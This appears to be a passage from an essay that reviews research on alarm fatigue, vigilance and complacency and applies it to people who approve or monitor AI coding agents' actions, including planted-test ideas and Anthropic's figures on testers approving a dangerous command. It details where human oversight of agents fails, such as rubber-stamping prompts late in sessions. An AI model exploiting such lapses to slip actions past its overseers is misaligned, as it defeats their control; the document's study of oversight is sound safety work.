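*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from Istanbul that put a laminated card under each bedside device in one intensive care unit. The card reminded nurses to check the device, set suitable alarm limits and recognise the different types of alarm. After 15 days, response times in the unit had fallen by 15% to 23%, depending on the type of alarm. Response times for critical alarms fell from 13 seconds to 10. Nurses were also adjusting limits to the individual patient more often, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. The card may have worked by making alarms more believable, by making them fewer, or just by reminding nurses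 that alarms were important.

The card may also have worked less well than it appears. The researchers gave it to one whole unit and compared that unit with three others, so any other difference between the units could have affected the result. The nurses also knew that observers were present. Several of the comparison group's averages are identical to the last decimal place before and after the trial, which is unusual for two separate days of observation.

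Reducing the number of alarms is easier than showing that it helps. Topçu and colleagues cite a study in which the total number of alarms fell by 31% after nurses adopted a set of alarm-management measures. But Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found little direct evidence about whether staff in quieter units monitor patients any better, and they warn against assuming that they do. Nurses with fewer alarms have more time for each, but if a hospital widens the limits that trigger alarms, they will also learn of some real problems later.

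Some of the hospital remedies have no obvious equivalent for agents. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A short delay before the alarm sounds would spare staff many of these, because a baby's oxygen reading often corrects itself. The same delay would not help when an agent has deleted a folder, because the folder will not restore itself.

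### Matching the response to the record

Laboratory experiments can control how often alarms are genuine, which hospitals cannot do. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995) that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be genuine, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. If three quarters of the alarms were genuine, these participants answered roughly three quarters of them. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none.

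Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are genuine is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. If 75% of alarms are genuine, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time, because she ignores some genuine alarms and answers some false ones.

The loss is much greater when genuine alarms are rare and important. In the earlier example, 8.3% of the first agent's surprises were harmful, and all of its surprises were worth checking. A monitor who matched her rate of checking to the rate of harm would check about one surprise in twelve. If she chose at random, she would on average catch fewer than one of the nine harmful ones. Learning from experience that most alarms are false can therefore lead people to ignore far more alarms than that fact justifies.

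In real work, people use whatever else they know to choose which alarms to answer, as the nurses in Philadelphia did, rather than choosing at random. Someone who answers only 8% of alarms may therefore pick the right 8%. The experiment is a warning about alerts that give no information except that they went off.

### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

People can also learn something from an alarm system when it is quiet. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer therefore distinguished two kinds of dependence, which Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler describe in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to do nothing while it is silent.

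A rational user would separately adjust her compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and her reliance (assuming nothing is wrong when it is silent). Her compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are genuine, and her reliance on the share of silences during which nothing is wrong. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner can ignore some of its alarms and still trust its silence completely.

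In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people manage this. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no help. Others had an automated aid that spoke an alert and was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

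One of the two faulty aids caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alerts were genuine, and the students could always trust its silence. The other never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures, so its alerts were always genuine, but when it stayed silent it was right 56% of the time. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

Misses had the effect Meyer's distinction suggests. Students whose aid missed failures kept checking the gauge when the aid was silent, which made them somewhat worse at the joystick task, but they answered its alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with a perfect aid. False alarms did more damage. Students whose aid was prone to them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alert, compared with 0.91 seconds for students who had no aid and had to spot the failure themselves. The false-alarm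 group also did worse at the joystick task, even before any alert had sounded. They kept checking the gauge while the aid was silent, although its silence always meant that nothing had failed and they could have given the joystick their full attention.

Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The most relevant here is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people who have dealt with many false alarms may conclude that the system is generally unreliable without considering whether its errors are false alarms or misses. The alerts themselves may also have been distracting. The experiment had about eight students in each group and failures in half of all trials, so it is better evidence that distrust can spread than of how far it spreads in other settings.

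The result applies fairly directly to automated reviewers of an agent's actions. A reviewer that raises many false alarms could be worse than none if its alerts slow the monitor down and she doesn't trust it when it raises no alert. Her distrust can help, since she may catch some of the reviewer's mistakes if she keeps checking the actions it let through. But this checking uses up her limited attention, and it would be a mistake if the reviewer rarely missed anything.

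### Air traffic controllers who did not stop responding

Some people keep answering alarms even when many are false. In the United States, a system alerts air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records surrounding 497 of these alerts and judged 47% of the alerts to be false. Control centres with more false alerts did not have more unanswered alerts, slower responses to genuine ones, or more aircraft that came too close, so the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent.

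Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which probably explains the result. They were already watching the same aircraft on their own screens and did not need the alert to notice most conflicts. When an alert was false, they could usually see why. An alert may go off because an aircraft is climbing towards another one's altitude, although the controller has already told the pilot to level off below it. She knows that the software doesn't take account of her instructions, so this false alert gives her no reason to doubt the next one. A nurse at the far end of a corridor who receives a room number has no such explanation for a false alarm.

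The alerts were also fairly accurate compared with hospital alarms. Just over half were genuine, whereas fewer than 1% of the alarms in Philadelphia needed action. The proportion counted as nuisances also depends on the method. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in the same kind of control centre were nuisances, based partly on how often controllers responded. That method would count a genuine alert as a nuisance if a jaded controller ignored it, so it can't reveal a cry-wolf effect.

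*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control centre and classified 313 as false. American controllers' steadiness when 47% of alerts were false is weak evidence of how anyone would respond when 99% are.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a useful case to study because they are rare. A household may get a few in a year, which is too few to overwhelm anyone and unlikely to make people stop noticing the sound. If false warnings make people respond less, distrust is by far the most likely cause.

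Researchers disagree about whether repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond to later ones. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

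Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found that the actual share of false warnings in a respondent's county did not predict whether that person would take shelter. Respondents had little idea what that share was, and they thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed that false warnings were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves.

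The two results measure different things. Death counts reflect what happened during real tornadoes, but they also depend on housing, time of day and access to shelter, and a statistical model can adjust for these factors only as well as they were recorded. Surveys measure beliefs directly, but what people say about taking shelter may differ from what they do when a siren sounds. The results could both be true if people don't keep count of false warnings, as the survey suggests, but still hesitate a little longer where false warnings have been common.

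Residents and forecasters may also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. A warning covers a much larger area than a tornado's path. Someone who sees a black sky, and later hears that the storm damaged roofs in the next county, may remember the warning as correct even if forecasters record it as a false alarm. This would explain why people overestimate the accuracy of warnings. As with the controllers, a false alarm does less harm to trust when the person can see what set it off.

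### Security warnings and the brain

The best evidence for habituation comes from computer security. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people images of security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning and kept falling with further repetitions. Participants only looked at pictures and did not find out whether the warnings were justified, so the experiment gave them no false alarms that could have taught them distrust.

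The researchers also designed "polymorphic" warnings, which kept the same message but changed their colours, layout or other visual features from one showing to the next. Brain activity fell considerably less as these warnings were repeated, and people also habituated less to them in a separate experiment that tracked their mouse movements.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to security warnings declined over the week but partly recovered from one day to the next, as one would expect of habituation rather than a settled belief. They then ran a field experiment in which people installing phone apps saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the standard warnings less and less over the three weeks, but the decline was much smaller for warnings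 that changed their appearance.

The field experiment is the more persuasive of the two for anyone who designs approval prompts, because it measured what people did. It also helps to separate the processes, because a new colour gives a user no information about a warning's accuracy and no extra time, so any improvement must come mainly from reduced habituation.

Changing a warning's colour won't restore trust in it, because a person who has correctly concluded that the warning is nearly always pointless will conclude the same when it is yellow. Making pointless warnings harder to ignore also uses up attention. Three weeks is long enough to show that varying a warning's appearance helps for a while, but users of coding agents see prompts every day for months and might get used to the variation too.

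### Odd actions are not designed alarms

Approval prompts and alerts from an automated reviewer are similar enough to these warnings that most of the findings apply. A prompt has the same frame, buttons and screen position whatever command it contains, so developers probably habituate to it and stop looking at the command. That may be why the developer missed the one changed word in the database request.

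Habituation should be weaker when the agent itself does something odd, because odd actions take many forms. Deleting a folder, opening a settings file elsewhere and shutting down an unfamiliar program look very different in a log, so the person monitoring it has no fixed signal to get used to. The actions resemble warnings that change their appearance, though nobody designed them to do so.

Distrust is harder to predict, because an odd action has no track record. A nurse can learn how often a low-heart-rate alarm is right because it is always the same alarm. After finding that the deleted folder held only downloaded packages, the developer might conclude that deleting this folder is safe, that this agent's deletions are safe, or that this agent is eccentric but harmless. Only the narrowest conclusion follows from what she saw. The broadest would lead her to dismiss the next surprise, even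 one of a different kind. None of the studies of nurses, controllers or householders measured how widely people generalise from one kind of alarm to another, but the students' distrust of a silent aid because of its false alarms suggests that people may generalise too freely.

Checking an odd action can also leave the monitor better informed. A nurse who finds a patient brushing his teeth learns almost nothing that will help with the next alarm. The developer spent ten minutes on the folder, but she now knows that her agent reinstalls packages when one is corrupt, and she could deal with the same deletion tomorrow in a few seconds. Like the air traffic controllers, she can see why the action looked alarming and why it wasn't. This works only if surprises recur in a recognisable form. If an agent's surprises are different every time, its monitor won't habituate, but what she learns from one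 check won't make the next one faster.

Overload carries over to agent monitoring with the least change, because checking takes time in any job. The nurses who had more than two patients took three times as long to respond as those with one, and a developer who runs several agents at once has a similar problem. But an overloaded nurse responds late, which researchers can time, whereas an overloaded developer may approve a request because that is the quickest way to get a waiting agent moving again. Researchers who looked for alarm fatigue among such developers by measuring slow responses could miss it, because the tired developers may respond fastest.

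## What happens to attention when nothing unexpected occurs

Suppose the developer replaces her agent with one that never does anything odd. After a month without a false alarm, the agent mistakenly asks to cancel a colleague's job on the shared cluster, and she approves the request because it looks like hundreds of others.

If people can't keep reading ordinary requests carefully after weeks without a problem, some harmless surprises may be worth the time they take. In that case, a company that removed all such surprises would make its agent's remaining mistakes harder to catch.

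### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, accuracy usually stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes.

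Events that need no response make the decline worse. People detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when harmless events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. A sudden change from a slow pace to a fast one harms detection more than a fast pace throughout. Someone monitoring an AI agent faces a similar change when the agent thinks for ten minutes and then runs forty commands in a burst.

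Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This is a bad sign for companies that rely mainly on telling people to review an agent's work carefully.

Psychologists still disagree about whether tired watchers lose sensitivity or raise their alarm thresholds. By the late 1970s most of the evidence pointed to a higher threshold. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell too, but critics replied that many of these tasks produce almost no false alarms from the start. When a watcher in such a task raises her threshold, her hits fall but her false alarms barely can, so she appears to have lost sensitivity. One explanation for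 a rising threshold is that people start a watch expecting more signals than they get, and report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. This resembles the probability matching found in alarm experiments.

These findings apply better to someone watching a live log than to someone approving requests. In most laboratory studies, the signal vanishes within seconds, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. An approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it. If the developer approves a bad request in her third hour, the cause is more likely to be impatience or misplaced trust than the classic vigilance decrement.

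### Exhaustion and boredom

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, argues that watching for rare events uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can replenish them. This account, known as resource theory, contradicts what most researchers had thought for decades, which was that such watching is easy and that people do it badly because they are understimulated. Grier (2003) also interprets the high workload and stress of these tasks as evidence for exhausted resources and against low arousal. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, adrenaline levels rose during three hours of dull watching as well as during a deliberately hectic task.

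The rival account holds that people stop attending because they have too little to do. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) describe this as a withdrawal of attention caused by underarousal, and Helton and Russell (2015) call such theories "under-load" models, in contrast to "over-load" models such as resource theory. In some versions, the watcher's mind wanders to more interesting things, as in the rare-target experiments described earlier.

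An experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration gives some support to resource theory. Forty-eight men watched a simulated air traffic display of 4, 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours. Their responses slowed progressively with 16 aircraft but not with 4 or 8, although boredom should have been worst with 4. However, other experiments with complicated displays found little or no decline over several hours. The 2025 review concludes that no single explanation covers all the results and that several causes often operate together.

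The two accounts differ on whether harmless surprises hurt or help the monitor. If she is exhausted, she needs rest, and investigating each odd action tires her further, but if she is bored, an odd action may make her more alert. Mackworth's telephone call seems to support the boredom account, since answering a call is not obviously restful, but it did give people a brief rest from watching the dial.

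### Complacency

A complacent monitor may be wide awake, but she has decided, often without noticing, that the automation doesn't need watching, and has turned to something else. Pilots and accident investigators talked about "complacency" for years before an experiment showed how it affects performance.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment in which 24 adults did three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The automation corrected most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and correct each of the others. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel but warned them that the automation was not fully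 reliable.

| Group | Malfunctions left to the participant in each ten-minute block |
|---|---|
| Constant high reliability | 2 of 16 |
| Constant low reliability | 7 of 16 |
| Variable reliability | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

The groups did about equally well in the first block. In each of the other eleven, participants whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more of the failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for participants with constant-reliability automation stayed low. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but didn't catch up.

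Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with a total of 40 participants. When participants had other tasks to do, those monitoring automation of constant reliability became worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes than those monitoring automation of variable reliability. When they only had to watch the gauges, participants caught failures very efficiently whether reliability varied or not. Complacency therefore seems to depend on competition for attention, so a developer who supervises an agent while doing her own work is likely to be more vulnerable to it than someone who only monitors.

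Participants with constant low reliability faced seven failures in every block, compared with an average of four and a half for those with variable reliability, yet they caught a smaller share of them. They did no better than participants who had only two failures per block, so these results don't show that people stay alert if the automation fails often enough. The researchers suggest that people settle on a fixed view of a machine when it behaves the same way each time they use it, but keep reassessing one whose performance changes. With only about six people in each constant-reliability subgroup, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from more frequent failures.

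The extra attention didn't appear to hurt participants' other tasks, as those with variable automation did just as well with the joystick and the fuel. That may not be true when people monitor AI agents, because reading a command properly can take minutes, while a glance at a gauge takes a fraction of a second.

Even the better automation in these experiments missed one malfunction in eight, far more than most people would tolerate in a product. Later experiments were closer to ordinary use, giving participants only one failure to find over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired participants' monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency as a way of dividing attention among competing tasks. They found it in both experts and novices, and practice alone did not remove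 it.

Looking less often at a reliable system can be sensible, as the base-rate arithmetic showed. It becomes complacency when the monitor checks less than the risk justifies, and she can't tell from a long run of good results whether she has reached that point. An agent that has made no harmful mistakes in 300 actions may still have an error rate of 1%, since an agent with that rate would complete 300 actions without a harmful mistake about 5% of the time.

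### Two hours of approving recommendations

The participants in the gauge experiments could ignore the automation, but someone who approves an agent's requests has to answer each one. A simulation at the University of Central Florida was closer to that job. For two hours, 131 students supervised four unmanned aircraft and confirmed or changed the recommendations of an automated assistant. In the easier task, the assistant counted green diamonds on a map. In the harder one, it marked enemy tanks for attack, and the students had to check that it hadn't marked friendly tanks, which looked very similar. The recommendations were correct 87% of the time for about half of the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

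In the tank task, the students with the worse assistant did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if errors kept people attentive. Their accuracy was fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell for an hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see from the map that the mission was nearly over. Among students with the better assistant, accuracy fell less and for a shorter time. Wrong recommendations mislead people who accept them, so a worse assistant should lower accuracy, but that doesn't explain why accuracy fell over time when the recommendations got no worse.

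The students also agreed with the assistant's tank recommendations less and less as they tired, whereas approval fatigue would make them agree more. The researchers suggest that tired students ignored the assistant because judging its recommendations took effort. The result may also differ because overruling the assistant in the simulation took one click, the same as accepting its advice, while a developer who refuses an agent's request has to work out what the agent should do instead.

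The assistant's reliability stayed constant for each student, as it did for the complacent participants in the gauge experiments. The simulation therefore can't show whether variable reliability would have helped, but it is evidence against the simple idea that more errors make a supervisor more attentive.

### Brakes that fail and brakes that work too often

The most useful experiments compare dangerous failures with harmless ones, because a harmless surprise isn't an error at all. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) did this with automatic emergency braking. Forty-eight people sat in a simulated automated car, which they had to monitor for failures as it drove through a suburb. The brakes missed hazards for some people, worked perfectly for others, and reacted to nonexistent hazards for the rest. Then everyone faced a potentially fatal failure.

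Drivers whose automatic braking was less sensitive, and so tended to miss hazards, were more vigilant and coped better with a dangerous failure. Drivers did worse when the car did more of the driving, whichever errors its braking system made. In an earlier simulator experiment, drivers went through nine practice events before the braking system failed to detect a pedestrian. Those who had learned to expect misses avoided the pedestrian better than those who had learned to expect perfect braking or false alarms.

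Needless braking is a fairly good stand-in for a harmless surprise, because it startles the driver, who looks for the reason and finds nothing wrong. Drivers who experienced these false alarms were less well prepared than those who experienced misses, which suggests that not every unexpected event can sustain attention.

A driver whose car brakes for shadows learns that the system is overcautious, though, and may reasonably conclude that it is unlikely to miss a pedestrian. A monitor who sees an agent delete a folder to repair a test gets no such reassurance, because an agent with unusual methods could just as well be reckless. Harmless surprises from an agent may therefore keep monitors more attentive than needless braking kept drivers.

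### Harmless events that carry no information

Engineers have also tried to keep people alert with meaningless alerts. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, nine students each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles in two four-hour sessions. The work required action only 2% of the time, and the students could read, eat, chat or use their laptops. In one session, doorbell-like chimes sounded at a varying rate to prompt them to look back at the screen.

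The chimes did not help overall. Average scores were lower with them, although the difference was too small to mean much with nine people. Some participants wondered why the system was prompting them when they were already paying attention. Only the most distracted participant, who ignored the screen for 31% of the session with chimes, showed a pattern of attention that matched their timing. The others were rarely distracted, so the experiment was a poor test of whether chimes help distracted people.

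Other meaningless stimulation has worked better. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites an experiment in which whiffs of peppermint or another scent helped people detect more signals, though the task felt no less demanding or stressful. A harmless event can apparently raise alertness for a while without giving people a reason to distrust what they are watching.

The effect probably weakens with use. In a thesis on unnecessary alarms in cars, Kass found that drivers reacted less strongly after several of them but were no less willing to accept the system as a whole. Drivers often know why such an alarm is unnecessary, for example because they can see that the car ahead is about to turn off the road. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, reserve the term "false alarm" for random activations that match no threat. An agent's odd action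 usually has a reason that the monitor can discover, so it is more like an unnecessary alarm than a false one.

### Why a harmless surprise differs from a failure

None of these experiments used a system that did its job correctly but in an unexpected way. Still, they suggest that a harmless surprise has two separate effects. It may briefly make the monitor more alert, as the telephone call did. It also changes what she believes about the agent, which can last much longer.

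Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 10% or 1% of her agent's surprising actions are harmful. If she checks one and finds harm, the chance that the rate is 10% rises from 50% to 91%. If she finds no harm, the chance falls only to about 48%, and after twenty harmless actions in a row it is down to 13%. It would take about 24 harmless surprising actions to cancel the effect of one harmful one.

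A failure gives the person monitoring an agent a lasting reason to check its work, but she may gradually stop checking if its surprises keep turning out to be harmless. Developers may briefly look more closely after a coding agent visibly fails, but this doesn't show that harmless surprises have the same effect. The argument for leaving harmless oddities in an agent to keep people alert must therefore rest on the brief alerting effect of surprise, and the evidence for that effect comes from studies of telephone calls and peppermint, not of AI agents.

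The developer may also learn from odd actions to look closely at deletions and unfamiliar folders, but this habit would not help her notice the cancelled job.

### Planted tests

Airports use a method called threat image projection to give baggage screeners something to find without waiting for a real bomb. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, a message identifies it as a test. If no message appears after a report, the screener treats the threat as real. A screener who misses an inserted image also gets a message, so she learns of the miss within seconds.

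The rare-target experiments suggest that screeners should miss fewer threats when threats appear more often, and the benefit may last. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first practise with frequent signals later do better than those who practised with rare ones, even if signals become rare. Feedback also helps. It would be harder to show that planted images help screeners find real bombs, because so few real bombs reach a checkpoint.

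The system also measures performance. The airport knows which images contain an inserted threat, so managers can calculate the share that a screener catches and see which kinds of item she tends to miss. Without these tests, they would have to estimate the miss rate from threats that nobody noticed. However, the quality of the measurement depends on the library of images. A screener can score well by learning what inserted pictures look like, and a high score on guns is weak evidence that she would spot unfamiliar explosives.

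A company could do the same for people who approve agents' actions by occasionally inserting a fake request that would be harmful if it were real. The software would have to ensure that approving the request did nothing, and then tell the monitor what she had missed.

With two hours a day and two minutes per action, the monitor in the earlier example can review 60 actions properly. If 2 in 1,000 are harmful, she sees a harmful one about once every eight working days. Replacing three of the 60 with tests would make roughly one action in twenty a test or a real danger. After twenty working days she would have faced 60 tests. If she missed 18 of them, her true miss rate would probably be between 20% and 43%. This estimate is rough, but far better than one based on real incidents.

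The tests take up 5% of her reviewing time, so she examines three fewer real actions a day. They take more time if she investigates each one for ten minutes before reporting it. Because they make danger seem more common, they should also lower her alarm threshold, so she will raise more false alarms about real actions. And if nearly every danger she reports turns out to be a test, she may start to treat a real one as a formality.

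A developer may also come to distrust the agent for things it never did, unless the software clearly labels each test as soon as she has answered. If she is only supervising on the side, frequent tests could annoy her, and unlike an airport screener, she can switch to a tool without them.

The main advantage of planted tests over harmless surprises is that their writers can choose what the monitor practises on. For example, they can include a request to cancel someone else's job, or a familiar database script with one word changed.

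## What has been measured in people who oversee AI agents

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured whether people overseeing a coding agent would approve a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they used Claude Code in a test environment, away from their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

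Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance alone can't explain the low score. The true rate for people like these in a setting like this is probably between 12% and 16%. How closely the setting resembles ordinary work is less certain. A tester in someone else's test environment has no customer records to lose, so a miss does her almost no harm, and under the rule for alarm thresholds she should approve nearly everything. A developer who knows her own project might also see more quickly that a command doesn't belong there. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual.

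Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result fits two explanations. One tester in seven may read commands carefully and catch almost any danger, or every tester may have a one-in-seven chance of catching any given dangerous command. If the first is true, a company could identify the good monitors and give them the risky work. If the second is true, it would do better to have several people check each risky command.

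Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It published the result in the announcement that made automated review the default, and a low human score supported that decision. The count is probably sound, because the vendor did the recording and approval is easy to score. But the result doesn't include how often testers refused harmless prompts. That rate matters because someone who refuses 14% of all prompts at random will also refuse about 14% of the dangerous ones. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers did the same, their 14% refusal rate for the dangerous command was four or five times their rate for ordinary ones, so they could tell the two apart, though not well. After 50 prompts, they refused the dangerous command only 5% of the time, so on the same assumption they could hardly tell the two apart.

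### Whether long sessions tire people out

Approval fatigue may explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could differences between the testers, since nobody met a dangerous command both early and late. Testers who approve everything at a glance get through prompts faster than careful ones, who may never reach their fiftieth. Unless every session had the same number of prompts, the late group probably contained more testers who were hasty from the start.

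Fifty harmless prompts in a row also give testers evidence that the agent rarely asks for anything dangerous. The experiments on rare targets suggest that such evidence makes people require stronger signs of danger before they raise an alarm, even when they are not tired. Habituation to a prompt that always looks the same would produce a similar decline.

Measuring how long people spend on each request would help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, review times that don't grow when the agent's operations become more complex, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A tester who has stopped reading would show the first two signs. One who still reads but now expects commands to be harmless might show neither. A mid-session break would also help, because rest should partly restore a tired or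 habituated tester's performance but shouldn't change what she has learned about the agent.

The decline accounts for few of the misses, whatever caused it. If testers had kept up the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and missed 874 instead of 910. They were already missing most dangerous commands before they had time to tire. They may have become used to approving commands quickly in earlier work with agents, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

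### Why users approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it takes this as a sign that many click through without reading. Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine other kinds of request more closely.

A high approval rate shows little about how carefully people review requests when nearly all requests are harmless. If 2 commands in 1,000 are harmful, as in the earlier example, a perfect monitor would approve 99.8% of all commands. Users who refuse 3% turn down 30 in 1,000, fifteen times as many as they need to. It matters whether those 30 include the 2 harmful ones, but usage data can't show this because nobody has labelled which commands were harmful.

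Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command, because a user may reject a plan without suspecting any danger. She may prefer another method or have just remembered a requirement, and revising the plan at that stage wastes almost no work. The 39% therefore mainly measures how often people want something changed.

Plans also give people more information to base a decision on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval methods of different agents and finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format. Previews of code changes and written plans are the most informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", where approving the command allows whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 incident reports the study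 examined, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't give the user enough information to decide. A 97% approval rate for such prompts could therefore come from users who read every one attentively.

The contrast could also arise if careful people used plans and careless people didn't, but a survey gives some evidence against that. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers about the code their agents write and the actions their agents take. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Many people are therefore careful with one kind of decision and careless with another. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than the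 rest, so knowing about the danger didn't seem to help. Perhaps those who use agents most both hear of more incidents and have less patience with approval prompts. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts of their habits, and the researchers did not choose the volunteers to be representative.

The 97% figure also leaves out people who have stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. The users who still answer prompts may be more cautious than the others, or may not yet have found the setting that turns prompts off.

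The contrast between how people respond to plans and to prompts shows that people who approve almost every command are still willing to say no to an agent. Plans are rarer and more informative than prompts, but they also differ in several other ways, so we can't conclude from the contrast that people would catch more dangerous commands if prompts were rarer or more informative.

### How oversight changes with experience

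Anthropic published a broader study of Claude Code's users in February 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops.

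Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor agents differently, but not necessarily less. New users approve each step in advance and so rarely have to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common were these:

| Reason for interrupting the agent | Share of interruptions |
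|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Most of this is ordinary steering. Some of the corrections, or the cases of "doing too much", may have involved dangerous actions, but stopping danger is not a separate category. The figures are good evidence that experienced users pay attention to whether the work is going well, which they can do by glancing at the results now and then, without reading the commands that produced them.

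The rise from 5% to 9% may have causes other than better monitoring. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each step. The experienced group is also unusual. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who had very bad results with the agent may have stopped using it long before that point. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same figures, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

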